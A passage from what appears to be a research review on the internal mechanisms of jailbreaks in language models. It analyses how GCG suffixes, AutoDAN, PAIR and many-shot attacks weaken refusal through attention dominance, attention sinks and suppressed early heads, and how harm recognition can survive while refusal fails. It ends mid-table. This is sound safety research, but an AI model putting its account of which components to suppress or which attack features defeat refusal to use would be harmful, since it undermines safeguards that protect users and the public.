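Removing information from a model can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to what that information represented. In Kwon's experiments, described earlier, on replies that begin with a few agreeable words, replacing the activation at the start of the reply with the average from harmful prompts restored refusal in 100% of cases. The average from harmless prompts did the same, so the first result is not strong evidence that a missing harm signal had caused the compliance. Any such replacement interrupted the continuation that the agreeable words had started, and the model went back to refusing.

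Kwon blocked tokens early in the reply from attending to the agreeable words and, as a control, removed the same amount of attention from other tokens. Blocking the agreeable words raised refusal by 21 percentage points (confidence interval 12 to 30), while removing an equal amount elsewhere did not have this effect. The amounts have to match because blocking a path that carries more attention does more damage, whatever information it carries. The same control would suit experiments on suffixes.

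Kwon then repeated the test on a base model, which has had no safety training and so no trained refusal for an attack to disable. Blocking attention to the agreeable words cut the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, and the control left it at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave a similar result. The agreeable words were steering the reply as earlier text ordinarily steers later text.

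GCG searches for tokens that make a compliant opening likely. A suffix could do this by pushing the model towards that opening while leaving the refusal signal mostly unchanged. Running the suffixes through a base model would show how much of their effect is unrelated to refusal. The comparison would be imperfect, because a suffix found on a chat model may have little effect on that chat model's base model.

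### How much of the attention output comes from the suffix?

Attention weights are a crude measure of influence, because a token with a large weight may carry a very short vector. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore used a dominance score, which measures how much of attention's output at a template position comes from one part of the prompt, such as the request or the suffix.

The attention update $y$ at a position is a sum of vectors, one from each part of the prompt. A standard way to assign a share to the part $P$, whose vector is $y_P$, is to project it onto the total:

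$$\text{share}(P) = \frac{y_P \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}, \qquad y = \sum_P y_P$$

The shares add up to one. If a part points against the total, its share is negative and the other shares add up to more than one.

In Gemma2-2B, which has 26 layers, the request's share at the template tokens began to fall at about layer 7, and the suffix dominated after about layer 15. This change over several layers is consistent with gradual loss, but the profile would look much the same if an early change at the template tokens had redirected attention in every later layer.

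Attention to the request might fade in later layers even without an attack, because earlier heads may already have copied the relevant information into the template tokens. The suffix also takes over, which is more telling, and Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes do so to an unusual degree.

Some suffixes work on only a few requests, including the one they were made for, while others, which the researchers call more universal, work on many requests that played no part in the search. Across their collection, more universal suffixes tended to dominate the attention output more strongly, as measured by the score.

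A plausible reason is that when most of what reaches the template tokens comes from the suffix, the activation there depends less on the request, so the choice of request matters less. A suffix with a small share would succeed only when the rest of the activation was favourable, for example when the request itself produced a weak refusal signal. The relation is still a correlation across suffixes. A search that went unusually well might produce suffixes with both high dominance and wide success, without one causing the other.

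If a suffix cut off all attention to the harmful request, the model would write something off-topic and the attack would fail. So either some heads at the template tokens still attend to the request, or the reply's own tokens attend to it later, once the reply has started compliantly. The blocking results fit the second possibility, because they indicate that the suffix has its decisive effect before the first word of the reply.

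### A share is not a projection

A suffix can have a high dominance score without lowering the refusal component of an attention update. Suppose the update has two coordinates, with refusal along the first. The request contributes (2, 0) and the suffix contributes (0, 8), so the total is (2, 8). By the formula above, the suffix's share is 64/68, or 94%, and the request's is 6%. But all the refusal in the update comes from the request, and if the request would also contribute (2, 0) without the suffix, the attack has not lowered the refusal component.

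The suffix could still weaken refusal in this example, either through dilution or because the new component causes later layers to reduce refusal. Arditi and colleagues described a different process, in which the heads add less along the refusal direction.

The two studies support different halves of one explanation. Arditi and colleagues measured the projection onto the refusal direction for a single suffix, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the suffix's share of the attention output for many suffixes. Computing the sum $\sum_j a_j s_j$ separately over the request and the suffix for each head would show how much of the lost projection comes from reduced weight on the request and how much from suffix tokens that point against refusal.

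*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) comes closest to making that connection. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention from later tokens than its content seems to warrant. Common examples are the marker at the beginning of a prompt, punctuation marks and chat markers. The paper reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks, and that reducing the influence of these sinks lowered attack success by up to 84%. That figure is a maximum, so the typical reduction could be much smaller.

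The paper then traces the effect to the refusal direction. The sink tokens cause changes along that direction that build up across layers and reduce the residual stream's alignment with it. The paper reports the same pattern in several models and for several kinds of suffix attack.

If this is right, the competition example at the start is incomplete. In that example, the suffix tokens took attention weight but contributed nothing along the refusal direction, so the whole loss came from reduced attention to the request. If the suffix tokens themselves cause changes along that direction, the case would be closer to the table's last row, where the suffix takes attention weight and also contributes against refusal. Measuring the loss would still require the projection onto the refusal direction, not just the alignment with it.

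### Attacks that aren't suffixes

The evidence so far comes from suffixes, mostly GCG ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues found much weaker dominance in handwritten attacks, which the position of the text could explain. A role-play scene usually comes before the request, so it can change the activations on the harmful words. The template tokens may then receive less refusal signal from the request even if they attend to it just as much. If the attention weight stays at 0.7 but the request's tokens carry 1.5 units instead of 5, the head adds about 1.0, almost the same as when a suffix took its attention.

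Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) argue in *Attention Slipping* that jailbreaks in general move attention away from the harmful request. For each attention head, they measured the total weight from the final prompt position to the words of the request, then divided it by the weight on those words when the prompt had no added text. A ratio of 1 means no change. They used 100 harmful requests and four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

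The GCG comparison used 60-token suffixes from before and after the search. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio was about 0.8 before the search and about 0.3 after it. The 0.8 roughly indicates how much attention a request loses to any added text of that length. The further drop to 0.3 must come from which tokens the suffix contains. All four models showed a clear drop.

They then examined AutoDAN, which places text on both sides of a request, and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long series of example exchanges before it. These methods have no simple "before" version for comparison, so the researchers made one by replacing a random part of the added text with the letter "x", starting with all of it and then 50%, 25%, 12.5% and none. As more of the real text remained, attacks succeeded more often and the ratio fell.

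The placeholders keep the prompt at a similar length, but a row of x's may attract less attention than any meaningful text, harmful or not. Ordinary conversation or fiction of the same length as the attack would be a fairer comparison, and it might also draw attention away from the request. The method also changes success and attention together, so it can't show that one causes the other.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the weak dominance of handwritten attacks. AutoDAN uses an automated search, and many-shot prompts can be very long, so neither is a typical handwritten template. The measures also differ, because Hu and colleagues count attention weights and ignore the information the tokens carry. A template could therefore take weight from the request while contributing little to the attention output.

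Their median also covers every head in every layer, and most of these heads probably have little to do with refusal. A head whose weight on the request drops from 0.02 to 0.006 counts as much as one whose weight drops from 0.7 to 0.21, since both ratios are 0.3. So we can't tell from a low median whether the few heads that add most of the refusal signal lose more attention to the request than the rest, or less. Yin and colleagues found that some heads that respond to harmful content stay active even when an attack succeeds.

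Ben-Tov and colleagues also designed a mitigation based on their account. It at least halved the success of GCG attacks while reducing the model's usefulness only slightly. This result is further evidence that the path matters for these suffixes. For attacks that surround or rewrite the request, researchers would have to measure both the weights and the refusal units on the request's own tokens, because either can fall while the other stays the same.

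## Which layers lose the refusal signal and which keep it?

Measurements at the final prompt position show that an attack has lowered the refusal signal, but not where in the model the loss began. To find its origin, Yin and colleagues identified the attention heads in earlier layers that normally contribute to refusal, then compared each head's contribution on refused requests and on successful attacks. Some heads contributed much less under attack and others more. More than half of the heads that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones changed little.

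### Tracing refusal back through the heads

The refusal direction appears reliably only from the middle layers on. Yin and colleagues extracted it from layer 12 in Llama-3-8B and layer 14 in Llama-2-7B. Both models have 32 layers, numbered from 0. Direct attribution would miss an attention head in an earlier layer if it only supplies information that later heads turn into a refusal signal.

To find such heads, the researchers used a basic property of matrices. If a matrix $W$ turns an input $x$ into the output $Wx$, then

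$$\hat{r} \cdot (Wx) = (W^\top \hat{r}) \cdot x$$

where $W^\top$ is $W$ with its rows and columns swapped. The vector $W^\top \hat{r}$ is therefore the direction in the input that produces refusal in the output. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) turns the input (3, 5) into (10, 3). If refusal lies along the first coordinate, the output's refusal component is 10. The corresponding input direction is (0, 2), and its dot product with (3, 5) is also 10.

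An attention head applies a fixed matrix to each token's activation before averaging the results. The researchers traced the refusal direction back through every head in a layer, added up the resulting directions to get one for the layer below, and repeated this down to layer 0. A head's score is the dot product of its output with the direction traced back to it.

This calculation leaves out MLPs and normalisation. Other experiments suggest that MLPs contribute a great deal to refusal. Yin and colleagues argue that normalisation should hardly change how heads rank against each other, because it rescales a token's whole activation. That is reasonable for heads within one run, but they also compare the same head across plain and attacked prompts, where normalisation could affect the comparison because the activations may differ in magnitude.

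As printed, the algorithm also leaves out the residual connection. It computes the direction for each lower layer only from what is passed back through the heads. But a head's output stays in the residual stream, so a head in layer 3 can add to the refusal signal at layer 12 without going through any other head. The scores for early heads leave out this direct contribution, so they only roughly indicate how much each head matters.

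### Heads that weaken and heads that strengthen

The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking. The researchers kept a pair of prompts only if the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attempts produced 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. These pairs may be unusual, since only 2 to 4% of attempts worked. The comparison also includes no failed attacks, so it can't show which changes distinguish successful attacks from failed ones.

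The researchers then sorted the heads by how much their scores overlapped between kinds of prompt. An overlap of 1 means that two distributions are identical, and 0 means that they share no values. They first kept the heads whose scores on harmless and refused requests overlapped by less than 0.5. If such a head's scores on refused and attacked requests overlapped by more than 0.5, it counted as stable. Otherwise it counted as suppressed or strengthened, depending on whether its average score fell or rose under attack. (The paper calls these last two groups "Adversarially Compromised Heads" and "Safety-Aligned Heads".)

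| Model | Layers analysed | Heads analysed | Stable | Suppressed | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0–12 | 416 | 80 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0–14 | 480 | 43 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0–26 | 1,728 | 200 | 62 | 83 |

In the two smaller models, more than 60% of the suppressed heads were in layers 0 to 3, while the strengthened heads were mostly in layers 5 to 12. The 70B model showed a similar separation, with suppressed heads in layers 0 to 6 and strengthened ones in layers 8 to 20. Only 40 successful pairs were available for that model, so its results are preliminary.

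The size of each group depends heavily on the cutoff. In Llama-3-8B, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the number of suppressed heads from 7 to 45 and the number of strengthened heads from 8 to 51. The two groups stay about equal in size as the cutoff rises, reaching 207 heads each at 0.9. Attacks that raised or lowered heads' scores at random would also produce two groups of about equal size, so finding both groups isn't very informative. Their separation by depth is more interesting, because random changes would be unlikely to put one group in the early layers and the other in the middle layers.

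When the researchers weakened the suppressed heads' contributions on plain harmful requests, Llama-3-8B answered 99.5% of them and Llama-2-7B answered 83.7%. When they intervened on randomly chosen heads instead, the rates were 4.0% and 10.2%. A randomly chosen head usually doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless requests, so the stable heads would have been a stricter control. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention by its effect on the replies rather than matching it to the drop that attacks cause. The experiment therefore shows that these heads can control refusal, but not how much of a real attack's effect passes through them.

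### What the attacking tokens contribute

Because a head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, its score splits into a part from the original request and a part from the attacking tokens. Yin and colleagues computed the second part as

$$C_J = \sum_{j \in J} a_j\, \frac{s_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $J$ is the set of attacking tokens, $a_j$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$, and $s_j$ is what that token carries along the traced direction. The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from harmless prompts, so the result is in standard deviations from the harmless average.

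The request's own tokens contributed about the same in both groups of heads, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The attacking tokens' median contribution was about −1.5 in suppressed heads and +1.5 in strengthened ones. In the 70B model, these medians were about −4 and +2.

The researchers defined the two groups of heads by whether their scores fell or rose, so their totals had to differ. The difference comes from the attacking tokens, which the definition did not guarantee. The researchers conclude that both groups respond to the harmful words in much the same way, but attention weights could also explain the similarity. If a head puts only 5% of its weight on the request, even tokens two standard deviations above the harmless average contribute just 0.1. The near-zero medians may therefore mean that both groups put little weight on the request.

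The suppressed heads scored well below the harmless average, which is zero on this scale. A head that had only stopped attending to the request might be expected to score near that average, so the result fits the idea that attacking tokens both draw attention away from the request and contribute against refusal. However, the raw harmless average may be above zero, in which case tokens that carry nothing along the traced direction would also have a negative standardised contribution.

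The strengthened heads are harder to interpret because they may respond to harmful meaning or to other features of attack text, such as odd wording or mentions of rules and restrictions. Wrapping harmless requests in the same attack text would help distinguish these possibilities.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a classifier on each layer to distinguish jailbreak prompts from benign ones. They report similar patterns in chat models and in base models, which have no trained refusal. A layer's usefulness for detecting jailbreaks may therefore have little to do with refusal. They also caution that separating the two kinds of prompts well at a layer does not show that the layer causes the jailbreak.

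### How much survives in the middle layers?

Yin and colleagues describe the activity that survives an attack as "Robust Harmful Features". They measured it as the average absolute activation of the attention heads in the layers from the refusal direction's layer onwards:

| Model | Layers | Refused request | Successful attack | Attack, strengthened heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12–25 | 0.0086 | 0.0062 | 0.0053 |
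| Llama-2-7B | 14–25 | 0.397 | 0.222 | 0.181 |
| Llama-3-70B | 26–40 | 0.0045 | 0.0040 | 0.0034 |

Activity under attack was lower than on refused requests by 28% in Llama-3-8B, 44% in Llama-2-7B and 11% in the 70B model, so "robust" means only that much of the activity remained. Suppressing the strengthened heads lowered it by a further 14 to 18%, so those heads support some of the remaining activity, but most of it has other sources.

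Even this may overstate how much refusal survives, because absolute values ignore the sign. Suppose two heads each contribute 3 units towards refusal on a plain request. If an attack reverses one of them to −3, their average absolute activation is still 3, but their combined refusal signal drops from 6 to 0. The comparison also includes no harmless prompts, so some of the activity that remains under attack might be present on any input, and we can't calculate the centred signal described earlier.

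The surviving signal may also represent harmfulness rather than refusal. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar in the late layers. Yin and colleagues took their direction from layer 12 of a closely related model, where the two would be hard to separate.

*AEGIS* (2026) reports that audio-language models can lose the refusal signal while keeping the harm signal. In successful attacks, the estimated probability of starting a refusal was near zero at every layer, but a linear probe could still distinguish harmful from benign inputs using the middle and deep layers. A detector that Yin and colleagues built from attention heads' activations is also consistent with a usable harm signal surviving.

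### Is refusal spread across many layers?

Experiments that remove one component at a time suggest that refusal doesn't depend on a few places early in the model, although the results for suppressed heads might give that impression. Kwon removed each of the 336 attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn, and none of the removals reduced refusals. Removing all attention in a middle layer didn't reduce them either. Removing all attention in the first layer stopped the refusals, but only because the model produced gibberish.

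Kwon removed the attention from each of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model in turn. Refusals fell substantially only for the first layer, from 100% to 69% on 16 prompts, and the text also became more repetitive.

These results are compatible with those of Yin and colleagues, who intervened on several heads together. If many heads supply similar information, a model can lose any one of them and still refuse, but it may stop refusing when a group of them is changed together. The group also has to be larger in a larger model. The same effect took 8 heads in Llama-3-8B and about 40 in Llama-3-70B, or about 2% of the heads analysed in each.

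Later layers also matter. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) examined a different kind of jailbreak and found the most influential heads in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. Yin and colleagues could not have classified heads in these layers, because they only traced the direction backwards from layers 12 and 14.

Different layers also seem to carry different signals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) studied refusal-related components in Gemma-2-9B. At layer 9, they mostly concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides, while at layer 31 they concerned the language of refusal, such as apologies and safety warnings. With the layer-31 components removed, the model still refused 75% of harmful requests and changed the subject in another 15%.

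To find where safety training stores refusal, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested the hybrids on prompts that only the safety-trained model refused. In a pair of Llama models, copying the first half of the layers produced refusals on 18 of 30 prompts, and copying the second half produced none. In a pair based on Qwen2, the two halves produced 8 and 9 refusals. Safety training had therefore spread refusal across the layers differently in the two pairs.

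They also copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers, adding whichever block helped most at each step. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. In five of the six, adding more blocks sometimes reduced refusals. A layer's contribution to refusal therefore depends on which other layers have received safety training, so researchers can't measure each layer alone and add up the results. Copying weights shows where training changed the model, but attacks may disrupt it elsewhere.

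In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, *Question, Then Affirm* replaced the activations across 22 token positions at one layer with activations from a run in which the model did not refuse. This removed refusal in all seven cases tested, whichever of layers 51 to 55 it used. The activation at layer 55 is the activation at layer 51 plus a few updates, so replacing either one replaces nearly the same running total. The matching results therefore don't show that each layer holds a separate copy of the signal. Replacing only the final prompt position removed refusal in four or five of the seven cases, which suggests that the other positions carried part of the signal.

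The number of layers that carry the refusal signal probably also depends on the model. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) reports that many newer models spread it over more layers, particularly mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parallel MLPs. Llama-2 and Llama-3 are older (2023 and 2024) and don't use that design, so their head groups may not be typical of current models.

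### What would a steady loss look like?

Two attacks can leave the same final refusal signal after taking very different paths through the model. In this made-up example, each number is the signal above the harmless average at the final prompt position:

| Pattern | After early layers | After middle layers | After late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused request | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Steady loss | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
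| Early drop, partly offset | −5 | 1 | 4 |
| Signal forms, then disappears | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Signal never forms | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the refusal signal is lost steadily, every group of layers adds less of it than it would on a refused request, so the gap keeps growing. Suppressed heads should appear throughout the model in this case. If later layers partly offset an early drop, the gap is widest after the early layers and then narrows, from 6 to 4 in the example.

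The head groups in the Llama models don't fit that pattern well. Suppression is concentrated in the first few layers, while many heads in the middle layers contribute more than usual, so this looks more like an early drop that later heads partly offset. But the early layers carry little of the refusal direction itself, so the drop is mostly a loss of information that would have helped produce a refusal signal later.

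Other evidence also suggests that information from early layers may be necessary for refusal but is not enough to trigger it. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) intervened on three neighbouring layers at a time, using 40 pairs of malicious and benign prompts, and measured how often this triggered a refusal. Intervening on shallow layers had almost no effect, and a strong effect appeared suddenly in the intermediate layers.

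According to *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026), the refusal signal depends mostly on the request's tokens in early layers and more on the tokens after the request in middle layers. Yin and colleagues scored heads only at the end of the instruction, so their scores reflect a change to the harmful words' activations only after a head has moved that change to the end.

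The head groups don't rule out a steady loss across the residual stream. Counting heads doesn't show how much each one adds, and the MLPs could reduce the signal slightly in every layer even while some attention heads increase it. The classification also stops before the middle of the model, so it doesn't show whether later layers lose more. Plotting the signed projection after every layer, for refused requests and the matching successful attacks, would show directly whether the loss is steady.

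Arditi and colleagues plotted something close to this for their one suffix, but they used cosine similarity with the refusal direction, so their curves don't show how much less each layer added along that direction when the suffix was present.

A real example resembles the last row of the table, though it involves an ordinary question format rather than an attack. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions about hazardous knowledge in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. For the open-ended questions that the models tended to refuse, the estimated probability of starting with a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. For the multiple-choice versions, which the models almost never refused, it stayed near zero at every layer.

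That flat curve partly reflects the method. The researchers estimated these probabilities with a tool that predicts the model's final output from each layer, and they trained a separate version for each format. The multiple-choice version was trained on prompts that the model nearly always answers with a letter, so it was unlikely to predict a refusal at any layer.

The refusal direction is a more independent check. At layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, activations for the open-ended questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with that direction. Activations for the multiple-choice versions had a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for benign prompts. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, but the effect was much weaker.

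Epifantsev and colleagues then removed the heads in Llama-3.1-8B that contribute most to choosing an answer letter. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of starting a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusal, but these heads account for only a small part of the missing refusals.

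## How can a model recognise harm and still not refuse?

To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model has to compute something that separates the request from harmless ones, and that result has to make a refusal more likely than an answer. Researchers say that a model recognises harm if its activations separate harmful from harmless requests, regardless of what it then writes. An attack could therefore succeed by preventing the model from recognising the harm, or by stopping recognised harm from leading to a refusal.

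### Requests that a model gets wrong

Zhao and colleagues, as described earlier, separated the two steps using requests that a model gets wrong. One harmless request that a model refused asked how to "strangle options", which is a way of trading in financial markets. For each request they computed

$$s = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

Here $x$ is the activation at one layer, and each $\mu$ is an average over requests that the model handled correctly. A positive $s$ means that the activation is closer to the harmful requests that the model refused. The average result depended on the token position:

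| Request | At the last token of the request | At the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The right-hand column is not very surprising, since the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last template token. The left-hand column is more informative, although the choice of datasets may have contributed to the result. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, and the accepted harmless group also included XSTest questions, so the two groups may be close partly because their style is similar.

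Over-refusal is also partly related to recognised harm. Weng and colleagues found stronger harm readings on the XSTest questions that models refused than on those they answered, though still weaker than on plainly harmful requests. In Kwon's small Qwen model, a probe gave XSTest questions an average harm score of 0.23, against 0.98 for harmful requests. The model still refused 59% of the XSTest questions, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless requests. Alarming wording can therefore trigger refusals even when the harm reading is fairly low.

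### A question that reverses the answers

Zhao and colleagues then subtracted average activations to get a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the template. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Llama-3-8B refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in Qwen2 and Llama-2.

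In Llama-2, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. This is weak evidence that they represent different properties, because the researchers computed them from largely the same requests but at different token positions, and the difference in position alone could have lowered the similarity.

Their best evidence is a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Strengthening the harmfulness direction should then make "Certainly" more likely, while strengthening the refusal direction should still make "No" more likely.

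In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The other models gave similar results.

Both directions cause refusals of ordinary requests, but they have opposite effects here, which a single property can't easily explain. However, the test doesn't show that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment of harm unchanged. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", so it directly affects the choice between "Certainly" and "No". If adding it also increased the recognised harm, the push towards "No" could hide that increase.

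Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of answered harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, while their harm representation hardly changed. However, the researchers report that the refusal representation also changed little, so this experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning removed it while leaving the harm representation intact. They describe their paper as an existence proof based on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and say that harmfulness and refusal may be mixed in other ways.

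### Scoring refusal one update at a time

Zhao and colleagues' experiments indicate that a model's recognition of harm can be separated from its refusal, but they don't identify which parts of the model turn recognition into refusal. Weng and colleagues studied this in their 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, each consisting of a base model and the chat model trained from it.

Their comparison of refusal words with compliance words, mentioned earlier, is called the refusal evidence score. It uses the scores $z$ that the final normalisation and the unembedding would give each word if the activation $x$ came from the last layer:

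$$\mathrm{RES}(x) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(x)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(x)}$$

The refusal list $R$ contains words such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "I", and the compliance list $C$ contains words such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". Softmax would divide both sums by the same number, so the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the refusal words' total probability to the compliance words' total probability. A score of 0 means the two are equally likely, and 2.3 means refusal words are about ten times as likely.

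The refusal writing score of an attention or MLP update $u$ is the change that the update makes:

$$\mathrm{RWS}(u) = \mathrm{RES}(x + u) - \mathrm{RES}(x)$$

Subtracting the average score on harmless requests removes any tendency to favour refusal words regardless of the prompt. For example, an MLP that raises refusal evidence by 3 on harmful requests and by 1 on harmless ones has a difference of 2. The differences for all the updates in a model add up to exactly the gap in refusal evidence between harmful and harmless requests that accumulates from the first layer to the last.

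To measure recognition, the researchers trained a linear probe on each update to distinguish 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones with closely matched sentences. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

### What attention and MLPs contribute

In all 36 models, harm was easier to read from attention updates than from MLP updates when results were averaged over layers. The gap was largest in early layers. Adding an early attention update to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate, while adding an MLP update made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation.

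The first part of this result is somewhat expected, because in the chat models only attention can carry information about the request to the measured template token. MLPs could still have made the harm easier to read, but in the experiment they generally did not.

In every chat model, MLPs contributed more to refusal in total than attention did. Further training increased the MLP total in all 18 model pairs and the attention total in 12, but it did not systematically improve the harm probes. Base models already separate harmful from harmless requests, so the training seems mainly to connect that separation to refusal.

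Chat models also tended to do a larger share of the writing in their late layers than base models did. Weng and colleagues added up all the positive MLP differences in each model and calculated how much came from the last quarter of its layers. The median was 23.0% in base models, close to the 25% an even spread would give, and 63.9% in chat models.

But the two kinds of model received different input in this comparison. The chat models had their chat templates, and the researchers measured them just before the reply, whereas they measured the base models at the last token of a plain input. For six pairs, they repeated the measurement with identical plain text at the same position:

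| Pair | Total MLP writing, base → chat | Share in last quarter, base → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 → 6.2 | 25% → 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 → 14.7 | 72% → 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 → 1.1 | 33% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 → 4.7 | 50% → 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 → 5.6 | 21% → 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 → 7.8 | 20% → 15% |

Total refusal writing in the MLPs rose in all six pairs, but the share in the last quarter of the layers rose in only two. Training therefore strengthens refusal writing in the MLPs fairly reliably. The shift towards the last layers may depend on the chat template, but removing the template also puts a chat model in conditions its training rarely covered.

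### What word lists can miss

These results could also depend on which words are on the lists. "I" is on the refusal list, for instance, but many helpful replies begin with it. Weng and colleagues tried three other pairs of lists on three chat models. One pair had "I" as its only refusal word, and the other two used words common in each model's own refusals and answers. MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and list pair, counting the original lists.

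The size of the effect was less stable. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP total was 16.7 with the original lists but 7.2 with lists of eight words taken from the model's replies. Attention scored slightly higher with these eight-word lists, at 7.7. Some of their words, such as "sentence" and "five", seem to reflect particular tasks rather than compliance in general.

The researchers also compared the refusal and compliance lists with 16 pairs of lists of randomly chosen words. In base models, MLPs wrote about as strongly for the random lists as for the real ones. In chat models, they wrote 4.2 times as strongly for the real lists as for the random ones, so a general increase in the size of MLP updates does not fully explain the increase in refusal writing.

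The refusal writing score may be wrong for earlier layers whichever words it uses, because training fits the final normalisation and the unembedding to activations from the last layer. Suppose an MLP in layer 12 adds 5 units along the refusal direction, and an MLP in layer 28 turns this signal into a high score for "Sorry". The refusal writing score attributes the reply entirely to layer 28, even though the reply also depended on layer 12.

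For a similar reason, Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers from their search. The 63.9% figure may therefore reflect the layers that turn refusal into words more than the layers that determine whether the model refuses.

Normalisation can also make an unrelated update look as if it writes strongly against refusal. Suppose each list has one word, and the refusal evidence is 6 on a harmful request and −6 on a harmless one. An update that has nothing to do with either word but doubles the activation's length roughly halves both scores, to about 3 and −3. The update's writing score is then about −3 on the harmful request and +3 on the harmless one, and the difference of −6 comes entirely from the change in length.

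### Linking recognition to refusal

The resetting test described earlier measured how strongly later MLPs depend on what attention brings in. Weng and colleagues ran the model on a harmful request and a similar harmless one, then copied the attention updates at selected layers from one run into the other, at the position just before the reply. This shifted the final refusal evidence by $T$. When they also held selected later MLPs at their original updates, the shift fell to $R$. The share of the effect that passed through those MLPs is $(T - R)/T$.

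| Model | Attention layers patched | MLP layers held fixed | Share blocked, harmful into harmless | Share blocked, harmless into harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | 11–13 | 14–18 | 64% | – |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 18–21 | 21–23 | 65% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-12B (48 layers) | 25–28 | 32–35 | 82% | 87% |

In Llama, patching activations from harmless requests into harmful ones had no clear effect to block. In Qwen3.5-9B, holding the MLPs fixed blocked only 19% and 11% of the patching effects, so the path through the MLPs is much less important in some models.

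The replies changed too. Gemma normally refused 14 of 100 harmless requests. It refused 58 after the patch from harmful requests, but 16 when the later MLPs were also held fixed. The reverse patch had a weaker effect, raising the number of harmful requests that Gemma answered from 4 to 22, so Gemma still refused most harmful requests without these attention updates.

These experiments are good evidence that attention supplies information that later MLPs turn into refusal. They do not show that this happens mostly in the last quarter of the MLPs, because every MLP in the table comes before that quarter. The patched attention layers are also near the middle of each model, whereas the gap between the attention and MLP probes was largest in the early layers.

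One control suggests that the middle MLPs matter more than the late ones in Qwen3-8B. When the researchers instead held fixed three MLPs from the last four layers, they blocked only about 30% of the effect. By the word-list score, however, the largest contributions come near the end of the network. The two results probably differ because middle MLPs establish the refusal signal and late ones translate it into words. But the control tested only one random choice of layers, and in Gemma a random set of later MLPs blocked nearly as much as the selected set.

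### Do jailbreaks hide the harm or block the refusal?

Both appear to happen. Weng and colleagues built a diagnostic tool called Sentinel, which combines the attention probes into one recognition score and the MLP writing scores into one refusal score. They applied these scores to four kinds of jailbreak in three models and found two profiles among the attacks that often worked.

ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to disguise a request as a harmless-looking task such as editing text, succeeded most often. Both harm recognition and refusal writing were weak under this attack. Under PAIR and AutoDAN, recognition was stronger, but refusal writing was still weak.

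GCG suffixes fit neither profile. The model wrote to the refusal direction about as strongly as it did on plain harmful requests, and the attacks succeeded less often. The prompts came from an existing collection, and suffixes made for one model often fail on another. The scores are averages over all prompts, including failed attacks, so they don't conflict with earlier evidence that successful GCG suffixes lower the refusal signal.

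Zhao and colleagues looked only at successful jailbreaks. They classified each prompt as harmful or harmless from its activations at the last token of the instruction, averaging $s$ over all layers. This table shows how many of the prompts that drew a harmful answer still counted as harmful:

| Model | GCG suffixes | Persuasive rewording | Templates | Plain harmful requests that the model answered |
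|---|---|---|---|---|
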